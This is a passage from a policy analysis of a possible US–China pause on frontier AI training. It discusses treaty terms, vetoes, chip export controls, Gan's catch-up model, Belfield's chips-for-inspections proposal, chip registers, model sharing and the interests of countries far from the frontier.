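A planned restart does protect the last few months of a pause, because a follower that cheated then would run out of time to overtake the leader. The same reasoning favours shorter terms. Two countries that doubted their monitoring could sign for 18 months and renew only if inspections had improved. But each renewal is another chance for the agreement to fail, and the work that the pause is meant to allow may take much longer than 18 months. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough to make advanced AI safe.

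### Who can refuse to let the limit go

The MIRI draft has no end date. All members would meet every three years, but only the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, could amend the agreement. Either could therefore keep the limits in place forever. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have controlled AI successfully for years, experts agree that the methods work, governments can prevent misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project exists to continue development. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

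Each condition is sensible, but each also gives a government that benefits from the freeze another reason to refuse to lift it. The United States could refuse in good faith, since experts will probably always disagree about whether superintelligence is safe, and a leader that already has the best model loses little by waiting. China would have the same veto but would gain less from using it.

Finke mentions letting a chosen group of signatories decide for everyone as a way round a deadlock. Two rivals would then argue about who belongs to the group instead. An expert body has the same problem if one side appoints most of the experts.

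A treaty could instead separate two decisions that the existing drafts combine. From a fixed date, the trailing state could have the right to train models up to the level of the strongest one that already exists, without the leader's consent. Going beyond that level would require both governments to agree that it was safe. This would stop the leader from using its veto to preserve its lead, but would still let either side block a more dangerous system. A smaller lead would give the leader less time to respond to cheating, so it would probably ask for better inspections before that date.

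## Chip controls, existing advantages and shared benefits

A right to train up to the leader's level is of little use to a state that can't buy enough chips. A follower takes longer to catch up if it has fewer chips or copies less from the leader, so a leader that planned to hold back for a year would be sensible to restrict chip sales and guard its models first. A trailing state would call those two steps containment, as Chinese commentators did when Amodei proposed both. The leader would take the same steps whether it wanted to make a pause safe or to stay ahead for good.

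At the end of 2026, Washington lets Nvidia sell China chips up to the H200 under licence, and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the export-control bureau, has pressed staff to approve those sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

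### How much time the restrictions buy

Gan calculates how much longer a leader could pause if it slowed either the follower's research or the diffusion of its own methods. A small percentage cut in the follower's research adds that percentage of the leader's lead to the catch-up time. The same cut in diffusion adds that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the lead and the difference are both six months, so a 10 percent cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. With larger cuts, the two effects differ more. The first four rows of the table are Gan's, and the last two come from solving the same equations with new inputs.

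| Change to the follower | Months to catch a leader that has stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Chip stock doubles every year instead of every six months | 13.3 |
| Own research a quarter slower | 13.5 |
| Diffusion half as fast | 14.9 |
| Twice as many chips | about 10 |
| Twice as many chips, and diffusion half as fast | about 12.5 |

In the model, research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so the leader would have to deny the follower 44 percent of its research chips to slow the follower's research by a quarter. That would gain the leader a month and a half, about half of what it would gain by halving diffusion.

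That ranking depends on Gan's assumption that the follower mostly copies. If the follower did more of its own research and needed only 7.6 months to catch up, a 10 percent cut in diffusion would delay it by less than 0.2 months, while a 10 percent cut in its research would still delay it by 0.6. Chip controls therefore work better than secrecy against a rival that copies little and worse against one that copies a lot, but nobody has measured which kind of rival China is.

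The restrictions also change what the leader offers by pausing. Without them, the follower in Gan's main example catches up after 12 months, as a one-year pause ends. If they halve diffusion, about a fifth of the original gap remains when the leader restarts. So the leader gives up a year of progress but stays in first place, which a trailing state suspected was the leader's aim.

The follower's people would be somewhat safer. In Gan's simulation of a 12-month pause by the leader, halving diffusion lowers the chance of catastrophe from 29 percent to 25 percent, or to 18 percent if the leader uses the extra time to extend its pause to 15 months. But these figures again assume that one country's success ends the danger from both. If it did so by stopping the other's programme, a Chinese official would be unlikely to count that as a benefit.

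The last row of the table suggests a bargain. A leader that sold the follower twice as many chips while halving diffusion would have about as much time to respond as before. If both sides then paused, the follower's catch-up time would be about 8.3 months after a year (8.6 without the bargain) and 5.1 months after two years (5.7 without it). The follower could buy chips openly, in place of methods it now has to copy. The bargain works only because Gan's follower starts with so few chips. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up much sooner, even if it copied nothing.

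### Chips in exchange for inspections

The Secure Chips Agreement in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) is the most direct proposal for tying chips to inspections. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to export nuclear material to non-nuclear states that do not accept inspections. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check whether states met them. Only states that passed could buy large quantities of the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this would give the sellers lasting influence, because chips go out of date within a few years and buyers would need new ones.

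The agreement would grow out of the present export controls in four stages. Chip companies would first report sales to a registry, which could start with only six firms. Next, the participating states would hold the last recorded owner responsible for any missing chip and carry out random audits. They would then require safety features in the chips, which could, for instance, verify a chip's location by how fast it answered a signal, or disable it without regular permission from abroad. The members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last stage.

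Belfield argues that this agreement would be better for China than the controls alone, because it offers a way to get them loosened. But he expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. He also proposes that the United States and its allies build the most advanced AI together, which he says would continue to keep China from competing at the frontier. China could therefore earn chips only through an agency it did not belong to, while the members used theirs to pull ahead. Belfield concedes that critics may see an unfair divide like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He replies that the controls will continue anyway, so the agreement should be judged against them. That comparison is reasonable, but the agreement is better for China only if the agency would really certify it.

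The MIRI draft is a better offer on this point, since China would help run the agreement from the start and members would normally approve chip sales to one another. Under either plan, the leader risks China buying the chips, breaking the agreement and keeping them. A remote shut-off would reduce that risk, but Beijing is suspicious of such features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips. Belfield mentions a milder feature, a limit on how fast chips can exchange data, which makes it hard to combine them into a large training cluster. Chips with that limit would suit a cap on training, because China could still use them to run models for its hospitals and factories.

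Inspectors would also need tools that export officials lack today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume regulators can check who uses a chip after its sale, spot smuggling through third countries and stop remote use, but do not give them the means to do so. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for checks that could start within about a year, covering where a chip is, who uses it and for what. They add that the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. If so, tools the US builds to enforce its export controls might later make it safe to lift them.

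The leader probably can't wait long to make this trade. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tighter export controls to keep chips easy to track, but warns that they could speed up the growth of China's own chip supply. Once Chinese factories make good enough chips, permission to buy American ones will be worth much less in a negotiation.

### Counting the chips that already exist

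Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each member would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction.

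Scher and colleagues reject counting only new chips, even though it would be easier, since the existing stock will soon be a small share of the total. They argue that a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's stock they make up. They also expect each government to assume that the other is hiding some chips.

A chip count would help the trailing state because the leader has more to declare. China would get a verified figure for the American advantage, which it could use to bargain over a ratio or over more chip sales. The count would not by itself narrow that advantage, since a training cap does not restrict the chips used to run models.

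The leader would be telling its rival where its computing sites are. Scher and colleagues regard this as partly a strength, because other members can more easily disable a few large sites if the owner breaks the agreement, but an American general may disagree. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a state less secure. Gan's model leaves out this loss of security and counts only the money spent on monitoring.

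A register could embarrass China too. Since 2024, American investigators have been looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought many Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into firms suspected of diverting chips to China. A Chinese company holding smuggled chips would have to hide them or admit to having them. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips that members declared on time. Washington would resent this, but without an amnesty the register would be inaccurate from the start.

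### Access to models and safety research

The leader could also share access to its best AI. Belfield describes two ways the allied project could do this. Users in every participating country could connect to one central model, or the project could send the model's weights to a licensed organisation in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it. He compares the second option to a uranium plant that sends reactor fuel abroad under inspection.

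A trailing state would get better AI for its companies and public services without having to build it. It would also depend on the leader, who could cut off a centrally hosted service in a dispute. Receiving the model weights would be safer for the trailing state, but the leader could never be sure of getting them back.

Sharing also speeds up diffusion, since a follower can distil any model it can query at length. This makes sharing unwise in a race. It is more sensible under an inspected cap, because distillation is a form of training and inspectors would count it towards the cap. A state planning to cheat would still benefit from studying the better model first.

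The leader still has a reason to be generous, because the agreement in Gan's game lasts longer when the follower expects a larger share of control over the technology. Guaranteed access to models would be one way to give the follower some of that control. But Belfield warns that the American government may refuse to share any of the benefits.

The leader would have less to lose from sharing safety research, because it lowers the danger from the follower's own systems. Gan models this without assuming that the danger ends when one country finishes. If the leader pauses for as long as it can and the follower builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the chance falls to 47 percent. In the model, this sharing doesn't help the follower catch up. In practice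 some of it would, since the training methods that make models obey instructions also make them more useful.

### A vote on the threshold

A trailing state would want a say whenever the parties adjusted the cap to keep up with better algorithms. The MIRI draft gives China a veto, the strongest say available, but the United States could then neither tighten nor relax the limit without China's consent.

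Belfield considers other voting rules for the allied project, namely consensus, one vote per state, and votes based partly on money, as at the International Monetary Fund. He thinks any of these could lead to deadlock or to other states outvoting the United States, so he expects Washington to decide and consult the others. Weighting votes by money or computing power would give the leader the most votes, which would reassure it and annoy everyone else. The United States holds about 16.5 percent of the votes at the IMF, and the biggest decisions need 85 percent, so it is the only member that can block them alone.

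Whether chip controls look like containment can depend on which forum runs them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN decide which countries may buy which chips, weighing safety, geopolitics and development. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so only the UN version would give it a seat.

### States far from the frontier

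Most countries have no developer near the frontier. A universal threshold seems not to restrict them now, and it protects them from accidents in laboratories they have no influence over. How much it might restrict them later depends on where it is set. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $41 million. At that price a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $200 million, which few governments would spend on one model. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's limit, costs about $2 million, and chips have become cheaper since. That limit would already stop a project that Brazil or Indonesia could easily afford.

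The terms around a cap may matter more to these countries than the cap does. The MIRI draft would cut off chip sales to outsiders and allow sanctions against them, and the American and Chinese governments would choose which other members could join their discussions. Chip controls already affect third countries without any agreement. The November rule requires licences for chip sales to five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, names them as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The rule is aimed at Chinese customers, but data centre owners in those five countries now need Washington's permission to expand.

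Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil had joined a Chinese alternative four months earlier. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Most members are developing countries, and none belongs to the G7. The organisation is meant to train people, arrange joint research, support open-source AI and help developing countries get access to the technology. Xi Jinping said AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

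SESEC's summary of the agreement mentions no training limits or inspections, so the agreement does not offer openness in exchange for them. China is the leading state in this group and is offering the others roughly the openness it wants from the United States. SESEC asks whether the result will be real pluralism or the spread of Chinese standards, since most members have little technical capacity of their own.

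In summit documents these governments mostly ask for help with AI and a say in how it is governed. The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, Russia, India and several Central Asian states, called for voluntary support for members' AI projects, respect for sovereignty, and a balance between development and security in international regulation (translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). In July 2025 the BRICS countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa, asked for governance centred on the UN and for access to AI for developing countries. China belongs to both groups, so these texts partly reflect its own position. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state, but neither can impose a limit.

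Countries far from the frontier have some bargaining power. A developer could escape a cap by moving to a country that had not accepted it, which Belfield calls a "compute haven", so the cap needs the consent of every country with enough land and electricity for a large data centre. Belfield also suggests a comparison with biodiversity treaties, in which poorer countries provide genetic resources and receive a share of what others make from them. He leaves open how much bargaining power these countries would have.

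A cap would also hurt these countries in a way that the size of their own training runs does not show. The best AI that most of them can own is a free Chinese model. Qi quotes JPMorgan's view that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to the American frontier in the summer of 2026 and were still free to download. A limit that stopped Chinese developers would also stop the supply of better free models, so a government such as Kenya's or Indonesia's could reasonably ask for guaranteed access to the strongest existing ones in return.
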